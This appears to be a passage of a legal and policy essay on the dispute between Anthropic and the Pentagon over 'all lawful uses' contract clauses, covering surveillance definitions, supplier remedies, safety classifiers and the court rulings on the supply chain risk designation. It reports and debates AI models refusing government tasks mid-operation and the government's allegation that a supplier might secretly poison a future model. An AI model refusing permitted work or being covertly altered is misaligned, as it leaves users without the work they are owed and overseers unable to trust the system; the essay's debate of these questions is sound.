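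Judges usually avoid interpretations that make some of a contract's words meaningless, and Carson's reading nearly does this. If analyzing bought data is never surveillance, the parties had little reason to mention it. The lawyer could answer that the phrase still bars the Pentagon from following a named person for months with purchased location data. That answer gives the phrase a meaning, but it doesn't fit the city example well. The model would be scoring people on months of their movements, and the agency would probably repeat the scoring whenever it bought new data. A neutral judge would probably find this to be monitoring. Carson himself said only that "maybe" the government would interpret the clause his way, and that history shows officials acting in good faith most of the time.

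Even if OpenAI's reading is accepted, the clause protects only US persons and nationals. Ranking a foreign student in the city would not breach it. Anthropic's limit has the same gap if "Americans" means citizens.

The opinion has less effect on Anthropic's limit, because the limit does not depend on whether the ranking is lawful. The Pentagon could still argue that both parties knew the intelligence business and used "surveillance" in its technical sense. It could then cite the secret opinion as evidence of what the word means. Anthropic could best prevent this by defining "surveillance" in the contract.

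### Who decides what counts as "mass"

"Domestic mass surveillance" is hard to define in a contract. As thezvi notes, it is not a standard term in American law, so drafters have no settled meaning to borrow. Almost anyone would call scoring two million people "mass" surveillance, but they might not say the same of scoring the 500 members of one church, even if it frightened people away from services.

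A numerical limit would be clearer but easier to evade. If the contract banned any analysis of 10,000 or more Americans, the agency could divide the city's residents into 201 batches and keep each under the limit. To prevent this, the contract would have to count related analyses together, and someone would have to decide which analyses are related.

The parties could instead leave out the word "surveillance" and describe the data and the output. A clause might forbid combining purchased records to produce profiles or scores of individual Americans. Anthropic seems to have been moving toward this approach. According to thezvi, it offered late in the talks to allow work under FISA as long as it didn't have to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. An official can't easily reinterpret a clause that specific, but the clause might not cover a method that nobody had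 thought of when the parties signed. A broad word such as "surveillance" would cover such a method but leave more to argue about.

Someone also has to decide when an exception applies. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on that chain beyond its usage policy. But Michael's objection is easy to understand if the Pentagon can get an exception only by asking, because the supplier would then make the decision, possibly during an operation.

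In the only known instance in the court record of someone at Anthropic asking about an actual use, an executive asked a software vendor about Claude's role in a military operation. The record doesn't show whether the concern was legal, moral or technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael wrote that the terms of service "clearly permitted" the use, so the two sides agreed on what the contract meant. Michael still listed the question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

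## What a supplier can do when it disagrees with the government's reading

Suppose the defense agency from the earlier example starts ranking a city's two million residents by how likely they are to protest. Its lawyers say the contract allows this, but the company that supplied the model would disagree. Nearly all of the supplier's possible remedies depend on it finding out about the ranking. A few could stop the ranking, but most would only compensate the supplier afterwards.

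### Finding out about a contested use

Anthropic probably would not have found out. It gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California evidence, which the government did not rebut, that its part in a Pentagon deployment ended when it handed the model to the department or a prime contractor (the firm that holds the main contract). After that, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change how Claude behaved, it would have had to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before deciding whether to install it.

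These facts helped Anthropic in court because they undercut the Pentagon's claim that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. They are much less helpful to a supplier that wants to enforce a contract, because the supplier would learn of a breach only if the customer, another contractor or a journalist revealed it.

OpenAI says that some of its staff with security clearances will be involved in its Pentagon deployment. That should help, but an employee who learns of a classified use generally can't describe it to colleagues who lack clearance. Those colleagues may include the managers who would decide whether to object.

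### Disputes under a standard contract

The usual disputes clause in federal contracts requires a supplier to keep performing while it argues with the government about what the contract means. The supplier first files a claim with the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. The officer normally has 60 days to decide, but can set a later date for claims above $100,000. A supplier that files on 1 March might get its first refusal on 30 April, by which time the agency could have ranked every resident several times. The supplier can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly hears money claims against the government, but an appeal can take years.

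The contract disputes system works well enough for a shipbuilder that thinks the Navy has demanded extra work, since it can do the work and collect the money later, but it works badly for a supplier that objects to surveillance. The agency has paid for the model, so the supplier may have lost no income, and the people being watched are not parties to the contract. The court can sometimes declare what a contract means, but it generally can't order an agency to stop the surveillance. Copyright law doesn't help either, because Congress has limited the remedy against the government to money, even when an agency has exceeded its license.

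A supplier could instead stop performing, on the ground that the government has seriously breached the contract. If a judge later rejects the supplier's reading, the government can terminate the contract for default and charge the supplier the extra cost of a replacement. Agencies that can't tolerate an interruption can use a stricter disputes clause, which requires the supplier to continue even when it alleges a breach by the government. GSA's long-standing terms for commercial software similarly require a supplier that thinks an agency has broken the license to file a claim and keep providing the software.

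Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon partly through other companies, which had agreed to its usage policy. This also made it harder to challenge the government's reading, because a supplier without a direct government contract usually can't bring a claim against the government. It has to ask the prime contractor to bring one, and the prime contractor may not want a dispute with its own customer over another company's model.

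### Other transaction agreements and the right to leave

The standard disputes clause doesn't automatically apply to an other transaction agreement, such as Anthropic's 2025 deal with the Pentagon, so the parties can write their own procedure. To prevent harm before it happens, they could, for example, let the supplier suspend a contested use for ten days while an arbitrator with a security clearance decides whether the contract allows it.

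Many of these agreements send a dispute up through the Pentagon to a senior official, whose decision is final under the agreement. The government therefore interprets both the contract and the law. The supplier might still sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but judges have disagreed about how far that court's jurisdiction extends to these agreements.

A supplier may also want to end the contract. The government can usually end a standard contract at any time if it pays for work already done, but the supplier can't do the same unless the contract allows it. OpenAI has said that it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon violated the terms. It could do so only after a violation, and unless the Pentagon agreed that one had occurred, OpenAI would risk being wrong. The government might also keep using the model after the contract ends. Anthropic couldn't remotely disable a deployed copy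 of Claude, so it would have relied on the Pentagon or a contractor to remove it.

A supplier can anger the government even by leaving in an orderly way. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it wasn't helpful during the six-month phase-out.

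### When secrecy closes the courts

A court may refuse to hear a supplier's contract claim even if the claim is sound. In 1861 President Lincoln hired William Lloyd to spy behind Confederate lines for $200 a month. The government paid only his expenses, and after his death the administrator of his estate sued for the rest. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court accepted that Lincoln had the power to make the contract but dismissed the suit. It reasoned that both sides of a contract for secret services must have understood that neither would ever speak about it.

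*Totten* wouldn't automatically block a suit over OpenAI's or Google's agreement, because the public knows that both exist. It could block a suit over a secret arrangement with an intelligence agency.

A more likely obstacle comes from *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft. It canceled the contract in January 1991, blaming the companies for delays, and demanded back about $1.35 billion of the $2.7 billion it had paid them. The companies replied that the government had caused the delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology, and they claimed another $1.2 billion. The government said that litigating this defense would reveal state secrets.

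The Supreme Court unanimously refused to help either side, so the companies kept the money they had already received and neither side could collect more. The Court said both sides had accepted the risk that secrecy would prevent a judge from deciding who was at fault.

When a court declines to decide, the side that already has what it wants benefits. If the agency is already running its ranking, it can keep doing so, and if the supplier's software is blocking the ranking, the block stays in place at least until the agency finds another model. The privilege applies only if the government formally claims it and a judge accepts the claim. A judge might also be able to interpret OpenAI's published surveillance terms without secret evidence, but proving that the Pentagon broke them would be much harder.

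### Blocking a use in the software

OpenAI's agreement, as the company describes it, includes a remedy that doesn't require going to court. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI keeps control of its safety system. That system includes classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and can flag or block them. A classifier can block the agency's first request to rank a resident, while a contract claim might take years to resolve.

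Classifiers are better at recognizing content than purpose. A request to score people on their likelihood of attending a rally looks much the same whether an agency wants to monitor protesters or plan traffic around a base. The agency could also ask the model for innocuous summaries and use ordinary software to turn them into scores. OpenAI must also decide what the classifier should treat as surveillance, so the question of interpretation remains, but OpenAI answers it instead of the government.

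The published terms don't settle what happens when a safeguard blocks something that Pentagon lawyers consider lawful. The Pentagon could argue that OpenAI promised a system for "all lawful purposes" and has failed to deliver one. OpenAI could answer that permission to use a system for any lawful purpose isn't a promise that the system will perform every lawful task, and that the Pentagon knowingly bought it with safeguards. Both readings are reasonable. The government blacked out the contract's "System Oversight" section, which may determine which term prevails.

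If OpenAI's reading of its contract is right, its safeguards give it some of the practical veto that the Pentagon objected to in Anthropic's case. The draft language about "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected, indicates that the Pentagon would prefer models that rarely refuse requests. Google reportedly promised to adjust its safety settings on request, which largely gives the government the final say over what those settings block.

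### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

A supplier can also refuse the clause before any contested use occurs. Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic refused. The 1950 law lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials and services. A company that willfully disobeys an order under the act can face criminal penalties.

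Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the act applies to usage restrictions. Its regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company doesn't supply. Anthropic could have said that its usage policy was a regular term and that it had no unrestricted version of Claude to sell. The government could have relied instead on the broader power to allocate services.

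Anthropic might also have had a First Amendment defense. Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that the company would have had to create new models that would carry out mass surveillance and autonomous killing whenever those were legal. He compares this to *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The argument is strongest if Claude had to change. If the Pentagon only needed Anthropic to delete two sentences from a contract, as the district court's account of the limits suggests, the government would have been compelling a sale rather than the creation of something new.

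Hegseth chose the supply chain risk designation instead, so no court had to decide. But the threat later helped Anthropic.

### The district court's ruling of 27 August

Refusing was expensive for Anthropic from the start. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that if the government's measures took full effect, they would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on most of them in August.

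The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, the government dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version.

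Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without public comment. Lin didn't believe this, for several reasons:

- The usage restrictions had been in force for two years, and the record mentioned no supply chain risk until the dispute became public.
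- Government lawyers said that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever the contract said, so accepting the clause would not have removed the supposed danger.
- Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.
- On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

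She also found that the government had violated due process by acting without giving Anthropic a chance to respond. At an earlier hearing, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude.

Lin's third ground was the statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, because Michael had written the assessment himself. Nothing in the record explained why the Pentagon could not use a less drastic measure, such as ending its use of Claude through normal procurement.

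Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and her ruling allowed it to end its relationship with Anthropic lawfully. She also rejected a separate claim that President Trump had exceeded his powers. But the government conceded that no statute let Hegseth bar defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

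### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Hegseth had based the designation on a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress allowed only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to hear challenges under that act, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In April the Washington judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of the Pentagon's AI supply during an armed conflict. The 2018 act is also worded more broadly than the law Lin applied:

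| | Section 3252, in the California case | 2018 act, in the Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a system's use | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" a product's use |

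The outcome in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, depended on the words "otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that they require no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. The test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Under this reading, a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks controls the product to deny some uses of it, however good its reasons.

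The majority thought the Pentagon had ample evidence. Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. Lin had given similar evidence little weight, noting that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the refusals and had not objected to the operation. But she was asking whether Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage, while Katsas and Rao needed only a reasonable doubt about whether Claude would do what the Pentagon wanted.

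Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At oral argument in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). In the core of her opinion, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), she wrote that under the majority's definition a person "manipulates" a doorknob by turning it. She thought the rest of the list called for a narrower meaning, limited to subversive acts carried out by deception. Otherwise, she warned, any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would automatically be a risk.

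The text gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and it wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But Henderson's reading makes better sense of the list as a whole, because almost every software company controls how its product works and declines to allow some uses. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind also count against the majority's dictionary meaning. The act also requires the Pentagon to find that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, but these limits are weak if judges largely defer to the Pentagon's findings.

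On free speech, the majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the reasoning at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract. The department acted against the company only after Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential. Henderson did not reach the free speech question because she thought the statute decided the case. The majority also rejected the due process claim, holding that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough.

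### How both rulings can stand

The statutory rulings don't contradict each other, because a company that openly restricts its product might fit the definition in the 2018 act without being an "adversary" under section 3252. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Both courts considered Hegseth's social media post of 27 February, which attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and demanded access for every lawful purpose. Lin treated the insults as evidence of Hegseth's motive, while the majority in Washington gave more weight to the demand for access.

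The difference comes partly from what each court reviewed. Lin reviewed the government-wide ban and the order to defense contractors, which reached far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Neither court has to follow the other, so both judgments can remain in force unless a higher court intervenes. Together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contracts and subcontracts, but they block the wider federal ban and stop the Pentagon from cutting Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business.

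Under Lin's ruling, the government may buy from someone else if a supplier rejects an "all lawful uses" clause, but it may not punish the supplier for criticizing it. The free speech part of that protection depends on proof of the government's motive. Anthropic had unusually good proof because the president and the defense secretary had expressed their anger publicly. If the government excluded a supplier quietly, the supplier would have much less evidence.

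Under the D.C. Circuit ruling, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier just for refusing the clause, provided it treats the clause as essential and can point to a risk that the supplier's restrictions will interfere with its work. Suppliers that accept the clause may also be at risk. Suppose OpenAI's classifier blocks the ranking of the city's residents because OpenAI honestly believes that the ranking is illegal. Since motive doesn't matter, OpenAI would apparently be "manipulating" its product to "deny" a use, and the safeguard that could stop the ranking in time would expose it to exclusion. The Pentagon would have some difficulty explaining why a safeguard it had agreed to was now a security threat, but it might argue that it had never agreed to this use of the safeguard.

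On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, a supplier that refuses the clause could still lose its Pentagon contract, but the Pentagon could not use the 2018 act to exclude it from other companies' defense work merely for openly enforcing its terms.

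## The case for leaving the reading of the law to the government

Defenders of the Pentagon's position can argue that somebody has to interpret the law, and that officials who answer to an elected president are a better choice than a software company, even if government lawyers sometimes misread it. Nobody has set out the whole case in one place. Its parts come from Defense Secretary Hegseth, his under secretary Emil Michael, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI, a think tank aligned with President Trump), and to some extent OpenAI. The best defense of the government's internal checks is an older one by Jack Goldsmith, who helped lead the Justice Department's revolt over Stellar Wind in March 2004.

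### Elected officials answer to voters

In his post of 27 February 2026, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer, a lawyer at AFPI, makes the same argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He wants "those most accountable to the American people" to set the terms of war, rather than profit-seeking corporations.

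The argument for letting the government interpret the law is strong for military decisions. If voters dislike a bombing campaign, they can vote against the president's party, and Congress can cut off the campaign's funding. Only Anthropic's shareholders and board can remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If suppliers set the rules, the limits on a military operation would also depend on which company had won the contract.

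Anthropic accepts much of this. In his statement refusing the clause, Amodei said the company understood that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". OpenAI goes further. Tillipman reports that Sam Altman told staff at a company meeting in early March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He explained that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether a particular military action was a good idea. But OpenAI makes only part of the government's case. It kept control of the safety system around its models, and Altman hoped the models would be good enough for the government to put up with that system "even if our safety stack annoys them".

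Voters can't judge a legal interpretation they haven't seen, which is a problem for the argument from elections. Americans re-elected President Bush in November 2004, eight months after his Justice Department had told him that parts of the Stellar Wind surveillance program were illegal. They learned of the program 13 months after the election.

A defender could answer that voters never read legal opinions anyway and judge presidents by results. Voters can judge a war that way because they can see its results, but they can't easily judge surveillance, which succeeds only if its targets don't notice it. Elections also put less pressure on a president who can't run again, although his party still has to face voters.

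The argument also includes no reason why elected officials shouldn't agree to a limit. Defense agencies used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, under presidents of both parties. Their officials answered to voters as much as Hegseth does, and they thought the bargain was worth making. Hegseth was entitled to want a different one, but when the government accepts a restriction in a contract, unelected executives haven't imposed it.

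### Somebody has to decide at the moment of use

A ship's crew that detects an incoming missile has seconds to respond and can't wait for a software company's lawyers. This kind of fear is central to Michael's risk memorandum, in which he wrote that Anthropic wanted "an operational veto". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* describes the same danger as "a private permission structure". Defense News reported that when the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion, Judge Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

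The word "veto" covers several dangers. One is that the company switches the model off, which Anthropic could not do to a deployed model. Courthouse News reported that at the May hearing Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, was answering a "headline-grabbing theory" in which the company would "pull the plug" as American jets were about to strike Iran. He called the theory factually incorrect, but he did not argue that a supplier should be allowed to do that.

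The model might also refuse a task because of how Anthropic trained it. This is a more serious worry, since a refusal mid-operation does the same damage whether or not anyone at the company intended it. The government's lawyer told the judges that a model failing during active operations could put service members' lives at risk, according to Newsday. Pentagon staff test each model before they deploy it, which should catch many such refusals but can't catch them all. An "all lawful uses" clause wouldn't prevent the rest, because a contract doesn't change what a model has learned. The Pentagon would need a differently trained model or a backup.

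The remaining danger is that an officer has to call the supplier for permission. As evidence that Anthropic wanted this, Michael cited a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, he said, its leaders asked for a real-time call before any exception to a red line. He left the meeting out of his 2 March memorandum and described it in a 24 March declaration, after Anthropic had sued.

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the same conversation as an offer to permit exceptions. Amodei had also said publicly that Anthropic had never tried to limit the military's use of Claude "in an ad hoc manner".

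Even if Michael remembered the meeting accurately, both descriptions can be true. A flat ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare requires no phone calls, because the answer is always no. Anthropic was loosening its ban by offering exceptions. But an officer who urgently needed an exception would have had to wait for a company to answer the phone, and Michael was right to think that would not work.

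The parties could have avoided the call by agreeing on the exceptions beforehand. For example, the contract could have allowed autonomous defense against incoming missiles and let the officer on the spot judge whether the situation qualified. The supplier could then object afterwards if it thought the officer had abused the exception. Michael's view that the military doesn't distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones would have made this harder to draft, though a missile interceptor seems fairly clearly defensive.

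Commanders can plan around a limit agreed in advance, but not around approval that is decided case by case. If a helicopter can't fly above 4,000 meters, that limits missions in the mountains, but it doesn't give the manufacturer a veto over them, because the air force can buy a different helicopter for high altitudes.

The government can reasonably reply that altitude is easy to measure and "mass surveillance" is not. People may discover that they disagree about an unclear limit only after the work has started. The overseas operation that the D.C. Circuit majority cited was such a case. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but commanders would reasonably prefer not to need such assurances. This is a good argument for clear limits and for settling disputes after the operation, but it doesn't show that there should be no limits.

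People with military experience don't all side with the government, either. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while AFPI says its own brief was the only one from an outside party supporting the government. Some of the officers may still have disliked Anthropic's limits, since someone can oppose the blacklisting of a company without agreeing with its terms.

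Urgency is also a much stronger reason to defer to the government on weapons than on surveillance. An agency that wants to rank a city's residents must first choose the data, buy it and link it to names. Some terrorist threats required quick decisions, but Stellar Wind ran for years, which gave the government plenty of time to show its interpretation of FISA to someone outside the executive branch.

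### A supplier is not a neutral reader of the law

Michael has said that the military's rules can't be "in the hands of one private company". Toh and Mullins, who quote him, describe an episode that supports his concern. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to bring AI into the analysis of battlefield intelligence, with Google as its main industry partner. Google withdrew a year later, after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir, a data analytics company, soon took over the contract. By April 2026 Google had reportedly signed a classified deal allowing any lawful use of its models. Google's view of military work had changed in those eight years, though the law of war had changed little.

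Suppliers also build their own values into their products. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the D.C. Circuit that the company trains Claude to follow principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. No voter chose those principles, though most Americans would probably approve of them. The principles may influence how the model answers an analyst in ways that no contract describes.

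The supplier isn't neutral, but it doesn't need to be if it is only declining to sell something. When Anthropic refuses to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, it isn't ruling on whether the surveillance is legal. The Pentagon can still use another model and defend its program as legal. An outside brief for Anthropic, excerpted by the Society for the Rule of Law, similarly claims that a private company has the right to configure its products as it sees fit.

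At the staff meeting, Altman predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If he was right, one company's refusal doesn't amount to a private veto over the armed forces. It also doesn't protect the public much, because the government can use another company's model for the surveillance. Anthropic's supporters can't easily claim both that its limits would have prevented mass surveillance of Americans and that they didn't hinder the government at all.

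The harder it is for a customer to switch suppliers, the more a supplier's refusal amounts to control over the customer. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a company that becomes "embedded in military systems" while keeping control over lawful operations. This is the hardest version of the objection to answer, because a supplier that the Pentagon can't replace has far more power than an ordinary seller. *The Washington Post* reported that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic told them to stop using it.

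An "all lawful uses" clause does little to reduce that dependence. Taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to choose targets, but Palantir owns it. A supplier that owns such a system can raise its prices or discontinue it, whatever the contract says about lawful uses. Toh and Mullins conclude that democratic control of military AI requires the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee key parts of these systems. They don't want the government to stop buying commercial technology, and they acknowledge that rebuilding this ability would be expensive.

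The risk that a supplier will rewrite its usage policy calls for a simpler remedy. Companies often reserve the right to do so, and no commander should have to keep checking whether the terms have changed. The contract can fix the policy as it stood at signing and let the supplier change it only with the Pentagon's agreement. The Pentagon would then know which uses the policy allows.

A supplier can enforce a conduct-based limit by pointing to the contract, but to enforce a reference-based limit it has to argue that the government has misread the law. The objection that companies shouldn't interpret the law therefore applies more strongly to OpenAI's published terms, which the Pentagon accepted, than to Anthropic's, which it rejected.

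Part of the dispute was about safety rather than law. In her March order, Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon claimed the right to decide which functions were safe for its AI tools to perform. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude would make mistakes. The company has an interest in avoiding blame for those mistakes, but it also trained the model and knows a great deal about how it fails. Government lawyers have no comparable advantage in judging what the model can safely do.

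### Lawyers, inspectors and reporters already constrain the president

The most serious argument for trusting the executive's interpretation is that many people inside and outside government scrutinize what the executive does. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Goldsmith argues that presidents after 2001 faced more scrutiny than any of their wartime predecessors. Government lawyers reviewed operations, inspectors general investigated them, reporters published leaks, advocacy groups sued and congressional committees demanded answers. He calls this arrangement a "synopticon" because many people watch one president, the reverse of a panopticon, a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate.

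Goldsmith's main evidence is that President Obama, who had campaigned against Bush's counterterrorism policies, kept many of them after 2009, including military detention without trial. He argues that the policies had changed by the time Obama inherited them. Courts had rejected parts of them, Congress had rewritten and authorized others, and internal critics had forced changes. The CIA's inspector general, for example, completed a severe review of the agency's interrogation program in 2004. On this account, a supplier that accepts the government's interpretation is relying on a system that eventually finds and corrects bad interpretations, not just on the lawyer who wrote this one. The system also makes officials more careful, because they expect their secrets to come out.

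The phone records program is a hard test of this theory, because the NSA was still running it when Goldsmith's book appeared, and none of the insiders who knew about it had stopped it. After Snowden's leak the following year, the system worked much as Goldsmith describes, and Congress ended the program within two years. But that correction depended on a contractor who was willing to face prosecution, and an AI supplier can't count on someone doing the same again.

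Some of the people Goldsmith relied on have also lost their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The administration also replaced senior military lawyers and removed the oversight board's Democrats, so fewer independent people inside the government are left to notice a bad interpretation. Reporters and advocacy groups still scrutinize the government, as The Intercept's lawsuit over the AI contracts shows.

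Margo Schlanger, a law professor who used to run the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, makes a criticism that applies even when all the overseers do their jobs. *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015) describes how intelligence agencies responded to the scandals of the 1970s by writing legal rules, giving courts a limited role in enforcing them and giving lawyers more power. She calls this approach "intelligence legalism" and credits it with reducing lawlessness. By 2013 the NSA had more than 300 people working on compliance.

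Schlanger argues that asking whether a program is lawful tends to replace asking whether the agency should run it. Lawyers are good at judging legality and have the standing to stop an unlawful program, but few officials have the job of arguing that a lawful program intrudes on people too much for what it achieves. Legal approval can also discourage debate, because officials can tell critics that the lawyers and judges have signed off. The phone records program went through years of legal review while producing very little useful intelligence.

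An "all lawful uses" clause extends this habit to suppliers. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance was a judgment about what the government should do with the company's product, and the clause would have removed that judgment from the contract. Schlanger's argument doesn't prove that a company should make such judgments, since she looked mainly to people inside the government, such as civil liberties officers with the authority to question lawful programs. That remedy also weakened in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security cut most of the staff of the office she had once led.

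### Congress should repair bad law

If surveillance law is out of date, the natural answer is for Congress to change it. Legislators would debate the change in public and it would apply to every agency and supplier, while a contract applies only to the parties who signed it, and often nobody else can read it.

Tillipman, a leading critic of the "any lawful use" policy, agrees with its defenders on this point. She argues that Congress and the courts should answer questions about domestic surveillance and lethal targeting, and that procurement law was never built to do so. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March illustrates the problem. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott had helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Altman then announced new limits on military surveillance in a social media post. The wording may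 have improved, but Americans' privacy should not depend on pressure from a company's employees and users.

Congress can correct a bad interpretation only if its members know about it and can discuss it. Most members didn't know how the government was reading "relevant" in the Patriot Act, and in 2026 they couldn't openly debate the FISA court's unpublished ruling on Section 702.

Congress has known for years that defense agencies buy Americans' location data without a warrant, so secrecy doesn't explain why it hasn't banned the practice. Government lawyers can fairly call the lack of a ban a choice by elected legislators. The argument for deferring to Congress is therefore strongest on purchased data, where a supplier that wants a stricter rule is asking for one that Congress had the chance to enact but didn't.

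Still, a legislature doesn't require every company to help with something by failing to ban it. Congress hasn't passed a law making AI companies accept all lawful uses; Hegseth introduced that requirement in a memorandum. Anyone who thinks Congress should set the limits of military AI has reason to object when the Pentagon sets them by contract, as well as when Anthropic does. Until Congress acts, the two parties will negotiate the terms, and each may ask for what it wants.

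### How much of the clause these arguments support

The claim about the moment of use is almost entirely right, because officers can't wait for a supplier's approval in the middle of an operation. Anthropic never argued that a supplier should be able to shut down a model that troops are using. The democratic argument is also right about who commands the armed forces, which Anthropic concedes. The worry that suppliers will change their minds justifies holding them to the terms they signed.

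Together these arguments support a ban on interference during operations. Under this ban, a supplier couldn't disable or degrade a deployed model, would have to keep supporting it for an agreed period after a dispute or termination, and would pursue most complaints afterwards. In the June 2026 memorandum, the president already told agencies to seek this kind of protection. The risk is that an agency could continue a use that breaks the contract, or even the law, until somebody with authority stopped it. That risk is easier to accept in combat than in a surveillance program that runs for months, so the ban should cover only active military operations.

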